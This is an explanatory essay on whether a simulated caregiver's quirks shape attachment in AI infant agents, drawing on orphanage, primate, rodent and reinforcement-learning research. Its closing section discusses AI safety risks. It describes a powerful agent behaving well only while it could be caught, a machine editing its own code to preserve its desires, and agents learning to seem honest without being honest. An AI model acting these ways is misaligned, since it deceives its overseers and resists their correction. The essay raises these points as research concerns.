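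Evidence from orphanages shows that human infants need more than a warm object. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) compared 95 children aged 12 to 31 months who lived in institutions in Bucharest with 50 children of similar age who lived with their parents. In Romanian institutions, one member of staff typically looked after 12 children. Each child from an institution went through the Strange Situation with the caregiver staff considered the child's favourite, or with one who knew the child well. The raters did not know which children came from institutions.

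| Attachment style | Children in institutions | Children living with parents |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 18.9% | 74% |
| Avoidant | 3.2% | 4% |
| Anxious-resistant | 0% | 0% |
| Disorganised | 65.3% | 22% |
| Too little attachment behaviour to classify | 12.6% | 0% |

Even these figures understate the difference between children in institutions and children living with parents. The raters also scored how fully each child had formed an attachment, from 1 (no sign of one) to 5 (a clear pattern). All 50 children living with parents scored 5, but only three of the 95 in institutions did. Of the 18 institutionalised children whom raters had classed as secure, 14 scored 3 or lower. A similar score would be useful for simulated infants, because matching each infant to the nearest attachment style always assigns it one, even if it has formed no attachment.

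No child in either group was anxious-resistant. Attachment theorists link that style to unpredictable parenting, and Zhou and colleagues' inconsistent caregiver produced a pattern they called anxious. Care from a changing staff seems extremely unpredictable, but most of the children who received it were disorganised. A caregiver that is unreliable in one simple way may therefore be a poor model of such care. However, the home-reared children also showed no anxious-resistant attachment, so its absence may partly reflect the raters or the sample.

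Researchers have studied one quirk of institutions separately, the number of caregivers. Zeanah and colleagues describe an earlier study of two units in one institution, one of which had cut the number of caregivers assigned to each child in a week from 17 to 4. Children in that unit showed fewer signs of attachment disorder, but the study compared existing units, so other differences between them could have contributed. Within the 2005 group, children who received better care (more sensitive and less detached, for instance) had more fully formed attachments, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive development and the amount of interaction. The amount of interaction did not itself predict attachment.

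The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, from which these children came, later ran a randomised trial. Researchers drew names from a hat to decide which of 136 children would move to foster families that the project had found and trained, and which would stay in ordinary institutional care (*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*). *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues, 2010) reports that the fostered children had better attachments when tested at 42 months. Because the children were assigned at random, the change of care was very probably the cause. We cannot tell from the trial which feature of institutional care harmed the children's attachments, because a foster home changes nearly all of them at once.

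By age 16, the project's foster care and comparison groups differed little in what they expected of other people. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 121 of the project's participants to make up stories from prompt words, such as one about a child who has done badly in a maths test. Raters scored each story from 1 to 7 for how much someone helped and comforted the character. Participants who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15. Among those who had, the foster care group averaged 3.79 and the comparison group, who were not assigned to foster care, averaged 3.60, a difference that could easily be chance. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 was more closely related to the stories than the quality of care in early childhood. The relationships were modest, but they fit the idea that children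 keep revising what they expect of caregivers.

### Whether the infant wants company

Harlow's experiments provide little evidence about the social drive. He gave four infant monkeys, aged 40 to 50 days, a door they could open to look at something. They looked at another infant monkey about as often as at the cloth mother, and at the wire mother no more than at an empty box. Six or seven weeks with artificial mothers had therefore not extinguished their interest in other monkeys. But looking at other monkeys doesn't show that the infants could get on with them, and Harlow wrote in 1958 that he had not yet tried to study whether their affection extended beyond the surrogate.

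The clearest sign that odd care might change the drive is indiscriminate friendliness, in which a child approaches strangers as readily as familiar adults. Zeanah and colleagues describe 1960s research in London nurseries that followed 26 children still in care at age four. Ten were indiscriminately friendly, eight were withdrawn, and eight had a preferred caregiver. In Bucharest, the institutionalised children averaged 2.17 out of 6 for indiscriminate friendliness, against 1.39 for children living with their parents, and 1.92 out of 10 for withdrawal, against 0.26.

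Among children in the institutions, withdrawal was associated with poor care and a poorly formed attachment, but friendliness to strangers had no clear relationship with either. Liking company and being attached to a person may therefore depend on different things, so a simulated infant that runs to its caregiver when distressed might also run to anyone else.

This friendliness may reflect a change in the children's social drive, so that any adult now attracts them, or it may be a sensible habit, because a child whose caregivers change every few hours does well to approach whoever is there. A habit should fade once the child has a family. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, indiscriminate behaviour in the Bucharest trial fell more slowly than withdrawal after a move to better care, and some other studies found that it persisted. A more recent study found that both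 indiscriminate behaviour and withdrawal tend to decline after placement. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* reports that foster care had its largest effects on IQ and on disorders of attachment and social relatedness, and that the benefits stayed about the same size up to ages 16 to 18. Family care can therefore repair much of what had gone wrong, but a slow recovery fits either explanation.

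In most simulations, the designer writes the infant's reward function and experience cannot alter it. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, infants receive +1 for comfort whether they grew up with a kind caregiver or a cruel one. A caregiver's quirks can change what such an infant does to get comfort, but not how rewarding comfort is.

The situation is different if the infant acquires its social drive. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) trained simulated birds that were rewarded only for curiosity, with a small penalty for moving. In one experiment, ten birds grew up together in a fenced field and another ten grew up without groupmates. Lee and colleagues then stopped all learning and measured how closely each group gathered, on a scale where 0 means tightly clustered and 1 means randomly positioned. The birds raised together scored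 0.40. Those raised without groupmates scored 1.19, slightly more spread out than chance, and largely ignored one another. The birds' liking for company came entirely from experience, so an odd companion could presumably have distorted it, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What the quirks of simulated caregivers could teach

Most of the effects in this part are inference, because few experimenters have varied a simulated caregiver's quirk and measured what happened to attachment.

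In Zhou and colleagues' model, the caregiver never leaves cell 0, and the infant tracks only its own position, its mood and how long it has been distressed. The infant therefore cannot become attached to the caregiver as distinct from cell 0. Suppose an experimenter trained an infant with the inconsistent caregiver and poor self-regulation, froze its policy and then removed the caregiver. The infant would presumably still go to cell 0 when distressed and wait there. A bout of distress that began in cell 5 would last 50 steps on average instead of 12.5. Harlow's monkeys also ran to the spot where the cloth mother usually stood, but when she wasn't there they ran from object to object, screaming. They had learned where she was likely to be, but they wanted her rather than the place.

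An infant agent whose caregiver is always at the end of the row also has no chance to develop a response to separation. After Harlow took the surrogate mothers away and let the infant monkeys see them only in occasional three-minute tests, the monkeys clung to the cloth mother for almost the whole test and hardly explored, although they had explored freely before.

Doyle and colleagues' scripted caregiver reacts only when the infant holds a point. They found that infants rewarded for novelty, disagreement or surprise set off its games far more often than infants that moved at random, but infants rewarded for learning progress did not. The script could also teach an infant to point once and then stop, because in the throwing game a single half-second point keeps the caregiver busy until the episode ends.

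In the second experiment, the simulator decided only once per episode whether the caregiver would respond, which could teach an infant to give up after one failure. At the 80% setting, an infant that completes one point and gets no response can be certain that none will come until the next episode, so it should stop pointing. A parent who independently misses one signal in five still has an 80% chance of responding to the next, and misses three in a row less than 1% of the time. The two caregivers have the same average contingency, but only the parent rewards persistence. Doyle and colleagues measured how well their infants predicted the world, not how soon they stopped pointing, so it is unknown whether any infant learned to give up.

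The scripted caregivers carry nothing over from one episode to the next, and in Doyle and colleagues' room the infant's short-term memory also resets. The infant can therefore never damage the relationship or need to repair it. It might learn that other agents' reactions have no lasting consequences, which would be an unfortunate thing to teach a machine that will later deal with people.

How much a reset matters depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With Zhou and colleagues' discount of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away, the length of an episode, keeps less than 1% of its value. Their infant would give almost no weight to rewards that far ahead even without resets. With a discount of 0.999, the same reward would keep about 61% of its value, and cutting off the future at every reset would remove rewards that matter to the agent.

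Measurements exist for a caregiver that replays a loop, because the rocking object in the chick experiment is in effect a six-second recording. Every chick imprinted on it, and most of the machines did not. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, curious agents were raised with an object that chose a new random action every ten steps, and they came to prefer it to objects of a different colour or shape. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is loose, but predictability may partly explain the difference. A curiosity reward runs out when the infant can predict the caregiver, and a short loop is very easy to predict. With a 40-second recorded embrace, the reward might run out before a curious infant had formed any preference.

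### Why the innate machinery matters

The monkeys, chicks and machines all had strange caregivers, but they differed in how much built-in guidance they had about what to attach to.

A newborn macaque's attachment seems to have a fairly narrow trigger, roughly a soft thing that the infant can cling to. Features outside the trigger have little influence, which is why four infants could drink from the wire mother for months without becoming attached to her. Softness alone isn't enough either. In the strange room, the infants often clutched a cloth diaper when their mother was absent, but it never calmed them. Experience fills in some details within the trigger, such as the face, and a caregiver's quirks can affect those. The infant with the blank-faced mother accepted cloth mothers as readily as the others did and objected only to their faces.

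A general reward-seeker has no such filter. A simulated infant in Harlow's cage, rewarded only for milk, would go to whichever mother had the bottle. Rewarded for surprise, it would soon ignore both mothers, since neither moves. Anything that reliably comes before a reward can shape the policy, such as the cell where the caregiver comforts the infant, the posture that starts a game, or a private code that the infant and a learning caregiver have developed together.

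There is another limit on what an odd upbringing can teach chicks. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks that spent their first four days with one virtual object in a world where nothing ever passed behind anything else. The experimenters then made screens rise on either side of the object and tested whether the chicks expected it to still exist once hidden. A learner relying only on experience would have had no basis for that expectation. The researchers concluded that the chicks' expectation withstands even evidence against it. If a caregiver vanishes at the end of every episode, an infant agent that starts with no such assumptions might learn that people vanish too.

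The drawback of narrow triggers is that a counterfeit can satisfy them. Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to a block of wood because it met the requirements. A social reward that responds to a soft touch or a smiling shape would protect an infant agent from learning its caregiver's irrelevant habits, but would respond just as strongly to a cushion or a picture. Widening the trigger to include more human characteristics also gives the caregiver's quirks more ways to shape the attachment.

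Whether a caregiver's quirks have a lasting effect also depends on when learning stops. Lee and colleagues say that curiosity produces a lasting preference only if learning stops after a certain period, because an agent that keeps learning will keep looking for something less predictable. In chicks, the period for imprinting closes within about a week, while Harlow's control monkeys could still attach at 250 days. A learner that never stops would absorb every quirk of its caregiver but might lose each one soon after the caregiver changed, so a quirk is most dangerous in an agent that learns freely and then stops.

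Infants also differ by chance, which makes small effects of a caregiver's quirks hard to detect. Pak and colleagues' agents differed markedly even though they had the same design and upbringing. With the best of the three reward methods, the time agents spent beside the object had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the chicks. To stand out from chance, a quirk would have to shift that time by roughly 24 points with three infants per condition, as in Doyle and colleagues' experiment, or by about 8 points with 26 per condition, as in Pak and colleagues' experiment.

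## How can an experimenter tell a social drive from an artefact of the caregiver?

An infant agent that keeps returning to its caregiver may find company rewarding, or it may only have learned that this caregiver throws balls when the infant points. An experimenter who only watches the infant with the caregiver that raised it will struggle to tell which. The experimenter can find out by changing something about the caregiver and seeing whether the infant's behaviour persists.

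### Swapping caregivers

Biologists have a similar problem, because a mother passes on her genes and also decides how to treat her young. They usually solve it by cross-fostering, which means moving newborns to another mother. In the best-known case, some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others do, and the pups of high-licking mothers grow up less fearful. In *Nongenomic Transmission Across Generations of Maternal Behavior and Stress Responses*, Francis, Diorio and colleagues (1999) exchanged pups between the two kinds of mother. Meaney (2001) explains in *Maternal Care, Gene Expression, and the Transmission of Individual Differences* that they moved at most 2 of the 12 pups into or out of any litter, because moving whole litters changes how the mothers behave.

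The pups' fearfulness depended on which type of mother raised them. Pups born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones were less fearful in unfamiliar places than any pups raised by low-licking mothers. When the fostered females had pups, they licked them about as much as mothers of their foster mother's type did.

Later work complicates this result. *Both maternal care received and genotype influence stress‐related phenotype* (Pan, 2018) points out that mothers lick some pups in a litter more than others, so pups with the same high-licking mother can receive different amounts of licking. *The role of interindividual licking received and dopamine genotype* found no direct link between the licking a female received and the licking she later gave. It did find an indirect link through dopamine levels in the brain, but that link depended on her version of a dopamine-receptor gene.

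Moving a newborn to another mother can also have effects. In *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, mouse mothers licked their own pups more than foster pups of the same strain, and fetched them back to the nest sooner. *Within-Family Environment and Cross-Fostering Stress Affect Behavior and Physiology in Wild Cavies*, a study of relatives of the guinea pig, concludes that fostering is stressful and that few studies control for it properly. Umemura, Imai and colleagues (2015) did include a control in *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice*. They used normal mice and mutant mice that make poor mothers. Some pups of each type were raised by their own mother, some by another mother of the same type, and some by a mother of the other type.

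Most of these difficulties disappear in a simulation. A scripted caregiver treats a foster infant like any other, and the experimenter can raise identical copies of one infant with different caregivers. A caregiver that is still learning will have adapted to the first infant design, so the experimenter should stop its learning before the swap or add Umemura and colleagues' same-type foster group. Human operators may favour the more appealing infant, so each operator should raise one infant of each design. *Social Competitiveness and Plasticity of Neuroendocrine Function in Old Age* used a similar control, dividing rat litters between two treatments so that both groups had the same mothers.

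The swap also has to come early enough. Mice fostered at birth have already developed inside another mother, so Darlene Francis and Thomas Insel moved embryos between two strains and then fostered the pups again at birth, according to Emory University (2003). In a simulation, the equivalent of the womb is anything the infant learned before the experiment. If every infant starts with a world model trained on scenes of caregiver A, A has influenced all of them, including those that caregiver B raises.

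### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose an experimenter builds two infant designs, one with a built-in reward for contact with a caregiver and the other rewarded only for novelty. The experimenter raises both with two scripted caregivers. Caregiver A throws balls whenever the infant points, while caregiver B is just as gentle but never plays. After training, the experimenter stops all learning and gives every infant one test session with A and one with B. The table shows the percentage of time the infants spent beside the caregiver, averaged over both sessions. All the scores are invented.

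| Infant design (invented scores) | Raised by A | Raised by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With contact reward | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Novelty reward only | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 45 | |

The table gives three results:

drive effect = 75 − 40 = 35

caregiver effect = 70 − 45 = 25

interaction = (80 − 70) − (60 − 20) = −30

The contact reward adds 35 points on average, and growing up with A adds 25. The interaction is the difference between A's effects on the two designs, which are 10 points for infants with the contact reward and 40 for the novelty infants. Playing ball therefore mainly raises the scores of infants that have no social drive, and an experimenter who used only caregiver A would measure a drive effect of 20 points, compared with 50 with B.

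If the experimenter had raised the contact-reward infants only with caregiver A and the novelty infants only with caregiver B, the gap would have been 60 points, the sum of the drive effect and the caregiver effect. The experimenter could not have separated the two. Meaney makes the same point about families. An anxious strain of mice usually has anxious mothers, so knowing how the mother behaves adds little to a prediction based on the strain, even though her behaviour matters.

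Average effects can also mislead. *Maternal Programming of Sexual Behavior and Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Function in the Female Rat* reports effects of the birth mother and the rearing mother on one measure of sexual behaviour. But rats both born to and raised by low-licking mothers scored higher than every other group. If one cell of a two-by-two table is 20 points above three equal ones, each average effect is 10 points, although neither cause does anything without the other.

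The separate sessions give more information than the averages in the table. Suppose the novelty infants raised by A average 60, from 90 with A and 30 with B, and the infants with the contact reward average 80, from 85 with A and 75 with B. The novelty infants look slightly more devoted to A, and their lack of a social drive shows only in the session with B. Doyle and colleagues compared their infants' predictions across caregivers in this way, but they never put an infant in a room with the other kind of caregiver.

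An infant's score may drop with an unfamiliar caregiver because it only wanted the games its usual caregiver played, but an attached infant should also prefer the caregiver it knows. The experimenter can tell the two apart by changing who plays the game and keeping everything else the same. If the familiar caregiver A stops throwing balls and the unfamiliar caregiver B starts, an infant that follows the balls to B was attached to the game.

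Three infants per cell would not be enough to detect the interaction in the table. An interaction combines four cells, so it is twice as uncertain as either average effect. With three infants per cell, an interaction has to exceed about 34 points to be distinguishable from chance, if scores vary between identical infants as much as they did among Pak and colleagues' best agents. With eight per cell, the threshold falls to about 21 points.

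### Replaying another infant's care

Swapping the caregiver changes many things at once, whereas yoked replay, which gives a second infant the caregiver's recorded responses to a first, changes only whether the responses depend on the infant's own behaviour.

Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, studied eight-month-olds and their mothers. Half the mothers responded immediately to their baby's sounds by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby. The other mothers did the same things when the experimenter told them to, in time with the babbling of a baby in the first group. Babies whose mothers responded to their sounds made more sounds than the babies in the second group.

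The recording should also match the infant's stage of development. In *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, babies of four, six and eight months saw and heard a display that either followed their own arm or repeated what a baby of the same age had produced, so the stimulation increased during the session in both groups. An untrained infant agent that received the responses recorded from an experienced one would lose control over the responses and also receive a different history of them.

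Yoking two simulated infants by feeding the first infant's entire experience to the second would be a mistake, even though it is the simplest method. The second infant would probably do badly with any caregiver, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the lack of contingency. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired agents on 57 Atari games so that one played and the other learned from exactly the same data. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly. In a stricter version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained player, yet it soon got worse in all but the easiest games. Their explanation is that a passive agent overestimates the value of actions the player rarely took and can't discover the error by trying them itself.

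It is safer to replay only the caregiver's responses and let the second infant move and learn for itself. The recording should contain commands such as "roll the ball to the infant" instead of exact movements, which would send the ball to where the first infant was standing.

Comfort needs more care, because it only helps a distressed infant. If the second infant is distressed 20% of the time and receives ten replayed comforts at unrelated moments, only about two will help, so it will have less relief as well as less control. The experimenter can instead record how long each of the first infant's bouts of distress lasted and end the second infant's bouts after the same times, wherever it is. Both infants then have equally long bouts, but only the first can shorten them by going to the caregiver. If the second infant seeks the caregiver just as often, the infants are not going there for relief.

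Yoked replay cannot show that an infant cares about people in particular. An infant that prefers a responsive caregiver to a yoked one might also prefer a working light switch to a broken one, so the experiment also needs a responsive object for comparison.

### Varying the script during training

Robots trained in a simulator often come to rely on its details. The standard remedy in robotics is domain randomisation, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes as drawing features such as textures, masses, friction and sensor noise from a broad range during training, so that the real world is less likely to fall outside it. The same paper extends the method to software agents by adding noisy text and temporary tool errors. An experimenter could vary a caregiver's delays, triggers and appearance in the same way.

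Varying conditions during training can make a large difference. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot was tested at walking under altered lighting and camera positions. It succeeded in 41% of tests when neither had varied in training, 48% when only the camera had, 87% when only the lighting had, and 90% when both had. But in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), camera position and table height mattered most for robots handling objects, while lighting and background on their own helped only modestly. So it is hard to guess which of a caregiver's features an infant will come to depend on. An experimenter should vary all of them together, then one at a time to see which mattered.

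Too much variation in training conditions can do harm. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's forward speed was off by 0.20 metres per second after training with a moderate range of conditions, 0.27 with a wide range and 0.35 with a narrow one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of conditions can also teach a robot to ignore things that matter.

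Changing the caregiver in every episode is a greater problem for attachment than for walking, because the infant has nobody in particular to become attached to. An experimenter can instead give each infant one caregiver for its whole life and vary the caregivers between infants. Behaviour that appears in all the infants is then unlikely to come from a quirk of one script. Alternatively, the caregiver's appearance could stay fixed while its response delays vary, which is closer to life with a real parent.

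### Strangers and people

The experimenter should keep some caregiver settings out of training, because an infant that copes with every response delay in training may still fail with a longer one. If the training delays ran from half a second to three seconds, the test could use five seconds. A caregiver that responds to a trigger the infant has never met is a harder test, and a caregiver operated by a person is harder still.

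The human operator should steer the same body that the script used, so that an unfamiliar appearance cannot explain a change in the infant's behaviour. Operators should not know which design or upbringing an infant had, and should meet the infants in random order, because operators adjust their behaviour to the agent they are dealing with. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which made scores harder to compare. An operator would probably also help a clumsy infant more.

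DeepMind's live tests took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or 183 hours. At that rate, testing eight infants in each cell of the invented table would take almost 5,900 hours, so most laboratories would have to run much shorter tests.

Failure with a stranger is also hard to interpret, because the infant may want company but not know how to get the stranger's attention. The experimenter can let the infant keep learning during some of the tests and measure how quickly it finds a way to get a response. An infant with a social drive has a reason to keep trying, unlike one that only learned to start a particular game.

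### Taking away the payoff

An infant that seeks its caregiver only for games, food or relief from distress should lose interest when these stop. An experimenter can test this by removing them and leaving the caregiver in place.

The infant must keep learning during this test. With a frozen policy it would go on visiting the caregiver forever, so its visits would not be evidence of a social drive. Even with learning switched on, a slow learner looks loyal because it keeps visiting for a while. Under the Q-learning rule, an action that no longer leads to any reward loses a fraction η of its value each time the infant tries it, so the value halves in about seven tries when η is 0.1 and in 69 when η is 0.01.

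An infant's persistence can also depend on how the caregiver behaved in the past. Suppose the caregiver used to comfort the infant with a probability of 0.1 per step. Twenty steps without comfort would have had a 12% chance, so an infant that remembers such waits has little reason to give up. For an infant whose caregiver never failed, a single miss shows that something has changed. The infant that was comforted less often might therefore persist longer because of the caregiver's old schedule.

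The best comparison is an object with the same history as the caregiver. If a blanket soothed the infant exactly as often as the caregiver did, and both stop soothing it, any extra persistence toward the caregiver is evidence of something beyond relief. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which benefits are incidental. If an infant is designed to find comfort rewarding, comfort is the object of its social drive, so removing comfort would discourage even an infant with the drive from seeking the caregiver. If the designer wrote in a reward for being near the caregiver, persistence only confirms that the code works. The test is most useful for drives that infants are supposed to have acquired.

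### Scoring by eye

A program can measure how long an infant stays near its caregiver, but deciding whether it "sought comfort" often takes a human judge. DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite is designed to make such judgements comparable. It uses 160 recorded scenes in 16 categories. The simulator replays the start of a scene while forcing the agent to repeat the recorded player's actions, then lets the agent continue by itself. Every agent therefore faces the same situations and attempts each one ten times. Judges watch the videos and mark only the first success or failure in each.

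This method ranked agents in nearly the same order as live sessions with people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 means the same order). The correlation with live sessions was 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.46 for how well the agents predicted human actions. The method took less than a sixth of the human hours that live sessions needed.

Testing an infant agent with a recorded partner has a serious flaw. Once the agent takes over, the partner stops doing anything, because its recorded actions would no longer make sense. A caregiver who plays and then freezes is close to the still-face procedure, so the test would upset an infant that expected a response. One proposed fix is to have a trained agent play the partner, and a scripted caregiver would also work.

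DeepMind checked its judges by mixing in reference episodes with known answers, and the judges were close to 90% accurate on these. If judges are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, true rates of 80% and 60% appear as 74% and 58%. Random errors shrink a real difference but don't create one. Errors that favour one group create a false difference, so judges should not know how an infant was raised.

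The wording of the question put to judges also matters. The DeepMind researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures and found that 59 were the players' fault. In the other 41, the judge had made a mistake or been very strict, or the player's answer was ambiguous. "Did the infant touch the caregiver within ten seconds of becoming distressed?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Did the infant want comfort?", but it may miss infants that seek comfort by calling.

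*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes having several judges score some of the same episodes to measure agreement. Raw agreement can be flattering. Two judges who each answered yes to 80% of clips at random would agree on 68% of them. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these judges agreed on 84% of clips, κ would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

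### Assumptions that every test shares

An experimenter can only test for differences that the simulated world allows. In Zhou and colleagues' row of cells, an infant that wants company, one that wants relief and one with a habit of going to cell 0 would all take the same steps. Doyle and colleagues' infants cannot perceive a face, so an experimenter cannot test the effect of varying one.

The same programmer also tends to write both the training caregiver and the test caregivers. If that programmer assumes that a caregiver always walks over to a crying infant, every caregiver will do so, and the experimenter will not discover that the infant has never learned to approach. Having someone else write the test caregiver, using only a description of its body and controls, would remove some of these shared assumptions. A human operator removes more, but can still use only the movements that the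 designer gave the character.

A thousand infants raised by caregivers A and B would give a very precise estimate of the difference between those two caregivers, but only weak evidence about caregivers in general. Once each cell has enough infants to detect the effects that matter, computing time is better used to add more caregivers.

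## Does the choice of caregiver still matter once the agent has grown up?

An infant agent that keeps learning after it leaves its caregiver meets new situations and rewards, which may erase what it learned from the caregiver. Some AI safety researchers expect hardly any of that early learning to last, so they would focus on the reward function and worry much less about the choice of caregiver. Their evidence comes mostly from human families.

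### The case that it matters little

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts two accounts of growing up. In one, a child learns certain patterns of thought and behaviour and keeps them for life. In the other, people never stop learning, and they settle into whatever suits their innate reward function in their current surroundings. They learn what feels good around their parents, then around their friends, and later as adults in society.

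Byrnes thinks the second account is right about most things. Adults change jobs, cities and partners, and in doing so try out ways of living that their parents hid from them or discouraged. He allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

He also argues that parents control surprisingly little of a child's reward. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded the moment they occur, perhaps thousands of times a day. Parents praise the child a few times a day, sometimes after misbehavior they didn't notice, and the child may not like the praise. In a simulation, the designer sets this balance. The caregiver's treatment of Zhou and colleagues' infants enters their reward directly, with a weight of 1 − α, while Doyle and colleagues' caregiver can only make the room more or less interesting.

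For machines, the argument is that programmers can design an agent's childhood but not the world it will later work in. If the agent keeps learning in that world for long enough, its behaviour will depend on its reward function and the world itself, and hardly at all on its first caregiver.

### Evidence from twins and adopted children

Byrnes sets out the human evidence in *Heritability* (2025). The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. The standard way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the two kinds of twins correlate on a trait by r(identical) and r(fraternal), the simplest model gives

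A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

E = 1 − r(identical)

A is the share of variation due to genes. C is the share due to the environment that siblings have in common, including their parents' general approach to raising children. E covers everything else, including luck and measurement error. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.25, A is 0.5, C is zero and E is 0.5, which is roughly what studies of adults in rich countries find. Byrnes concludes that knowing about the adoptive home would barely help you guess whether someone adopted at birth will become an anxious adult.

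But a C of zero means only that differences among the homes in the study had little effect on the adults. These studies mostly leave out severe poverty, and Byrnes excludes flagrant abuse and neglect from his claim. If nearly every home in a study gives children what they need, C could be zero even if homes are essential. The Bucharest institutions were far outside the range of homes in these studies, and so is a caregiver that punishes its infant every time the infant approaches.

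The simple formulas can also miss an effect of the home. Suppose genes acting separately account for 20% of the variation in a trait, particular combinations of genes for another 20%, the home for 10% and everything else for 50%. Identical twins share the first three, so they correlate at 0.5. Fraternal twins share half of the first, about a quarter of the second (for the simplest combinations) and all of the third, so they correlate at about 0.25. The formulas then give a C of zero, although the home accounts for 10% of the variation. Adoption studies don't have this problem and also often find a C near zero for adult traits, so the result probably isn't just an artefact of the formulas.

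Heritability also includes genetic effects that depend on how other people treat someone. Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist whose book Byrnes discusses, repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that starves, bullies and excludes red-haired children. Their test scores would fall, and the genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. Human operators who favour appealing infant agents would cause the same confusion in a simulation.

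Criminologists disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. Burt and Simons (2014), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Heritability Studies*, noted that twin studies of crime always report a heritability of around 50% and almost no effect of the shared environment. They argued that the method overstates heritability and understates the effect of the shared environment, and that genes and environment don't have separate effects to measure. They wanted criminologists to stop doing such studies. Barnes and colleagues (2014) defended the method, quoting a claim that its flaws are no worse than those of ordinary observational research, and Burt and Simons (2015) maintained their position in a reply. For an experimenter choosing a caregiver, the exact percentage matters less than the range of homes studied, because even a perfect study of ordinary families would not tell us how a caregiver unlike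 any parent affects an infant.

Typically, about half the variation among people comes from neither genes nor the shared home. Researchers have looked for its source in things like birth order and parents treating siblings differently, but have mostly failed to find it. Machines can vary in the same way, as Pak and colleagues' agents did.

### Why childhood might leave a mark anyway

People who think upbringing matters little for AI start from the human case but doubt that it carries over, partly because human lives are short. Perhaps anyone who lived for a thousand years among many cultures would end up in whichever suited them best.

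An AI system may also do something irreversible early on. Suppose the difference in behavior caused by two upbringings halves every year. After three months, 84% of it remains, so the upbringing will still strongly affect a decision made then. If that decision causes harm, the harm may remain even after the difference has faded.

Human adults can't easily preserve their childhood desires, but a machine may be able to edit its own code to protect whatever it wants at the time. The sooner it does so, the more of its childhood desires it keeps. A machine's childhood may also be too unlike a human one for the twin studies to be useful here.

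A reader of Byrnes's 2023 essay added another reason, which is that a learner finds out only about the rewards it encounters. If early experience leads it into one region of possible behaviour, it may need more than a lifetime to reach a better one, even though nothing prevents it from getting there.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes raises a different worry, that human decency may depend partly on the chance of getting caught. An infant agent is weaker than its caregiver, but a grown one might be far more powerful than anybody who could object to its behaviour. It could then stop behaving well even though it remembered everything it had been taught. After going back and forth on this for a long time, Byrnes now thinks an agent can take pride in being honest whether or not anyone is watching, but only if its motives develop in a certain way.

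Byrnes doubts that designers could keep an agent honest by letting it first win a caregiver's approval honestly and then fixing that motive in place before it discovers deceit. The caregiver reacts to how the agent comes across, so seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

### Raising a machine in a human family

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), by Jilk and colleagues, makes the most careful case for a family upbringing. They think it is reasonable to predict the behaviour of machines that copy the essential computations of the human brain partly from human behaviour. They would first build in basic drives that promote social interaction, including some that resemble the human drives to care for others and to belong. Rewards would also fade once the machine has had enough, as the reward of food does for a person who has eaten, which should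 discourage it from pursuing anything without limit. They would then raise the machine among people who treat it well and set a good example.

This is a much better proposal than raising a machine kindly and hoping. Loving care works on children only because evolution built machinery inside them to respond to it. Expecting care to work without that machinery is like the science-fiction story in which a captain takes a lever from an enemy ship that can pass through asteroids, moves it to his own ship, and finds that his ship can now do the same.

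The inborn machinery that lets an animal respond to its surroundings is easy to overlook because it is always there. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs genes for growing the coat, genes for sensing the temperature and some connection between them. That is more than an animal with a permanently thick coat needs, even though the cold seems to produce the coat. Human children who hear a jumble of half-languages grow up speaking a proper language with a grammar, so they do more than copy, while a lizard in the same house learns no language. Even the wolves and chimpanzees that hurt the people who raised them presumably had some social drives, but not the right ones.

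Those who make this argument add that if you knew how to build an agent that becomes kind in response to kind parents, you could probably build a kind agent directly, and more easily. That seems too strong, because a general learner responds to nearly everything it meets, so sensitivity to the environment doesn't always need special mechanisms. Lee and colleagues' simulated birds came to prefer company without being rewarded for it. But wanting company is very different from caring what happens to your companions. None of the simulated infants described so far became kind through good care alone, but too few experimenters have tried for that to mean much.

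Jilk and colleagues' plan escapes the lever objection because they would build human social drives into the agent before raising it. The weak point is building in those drives. One of the paper's co-authors has since decided that the approach is inadequate, partly because human social drives are so hard to copy and partly because people with normal drives behave badly outside the societies that keep them in check. Byrnes points out that human drives have always come with a human body, human culture and human speed, so the same drives might make a machine behave differently. He also thinks software that recognises people on video could let a designer choose whom the machine admires, which parents cannot do with their teenagers.

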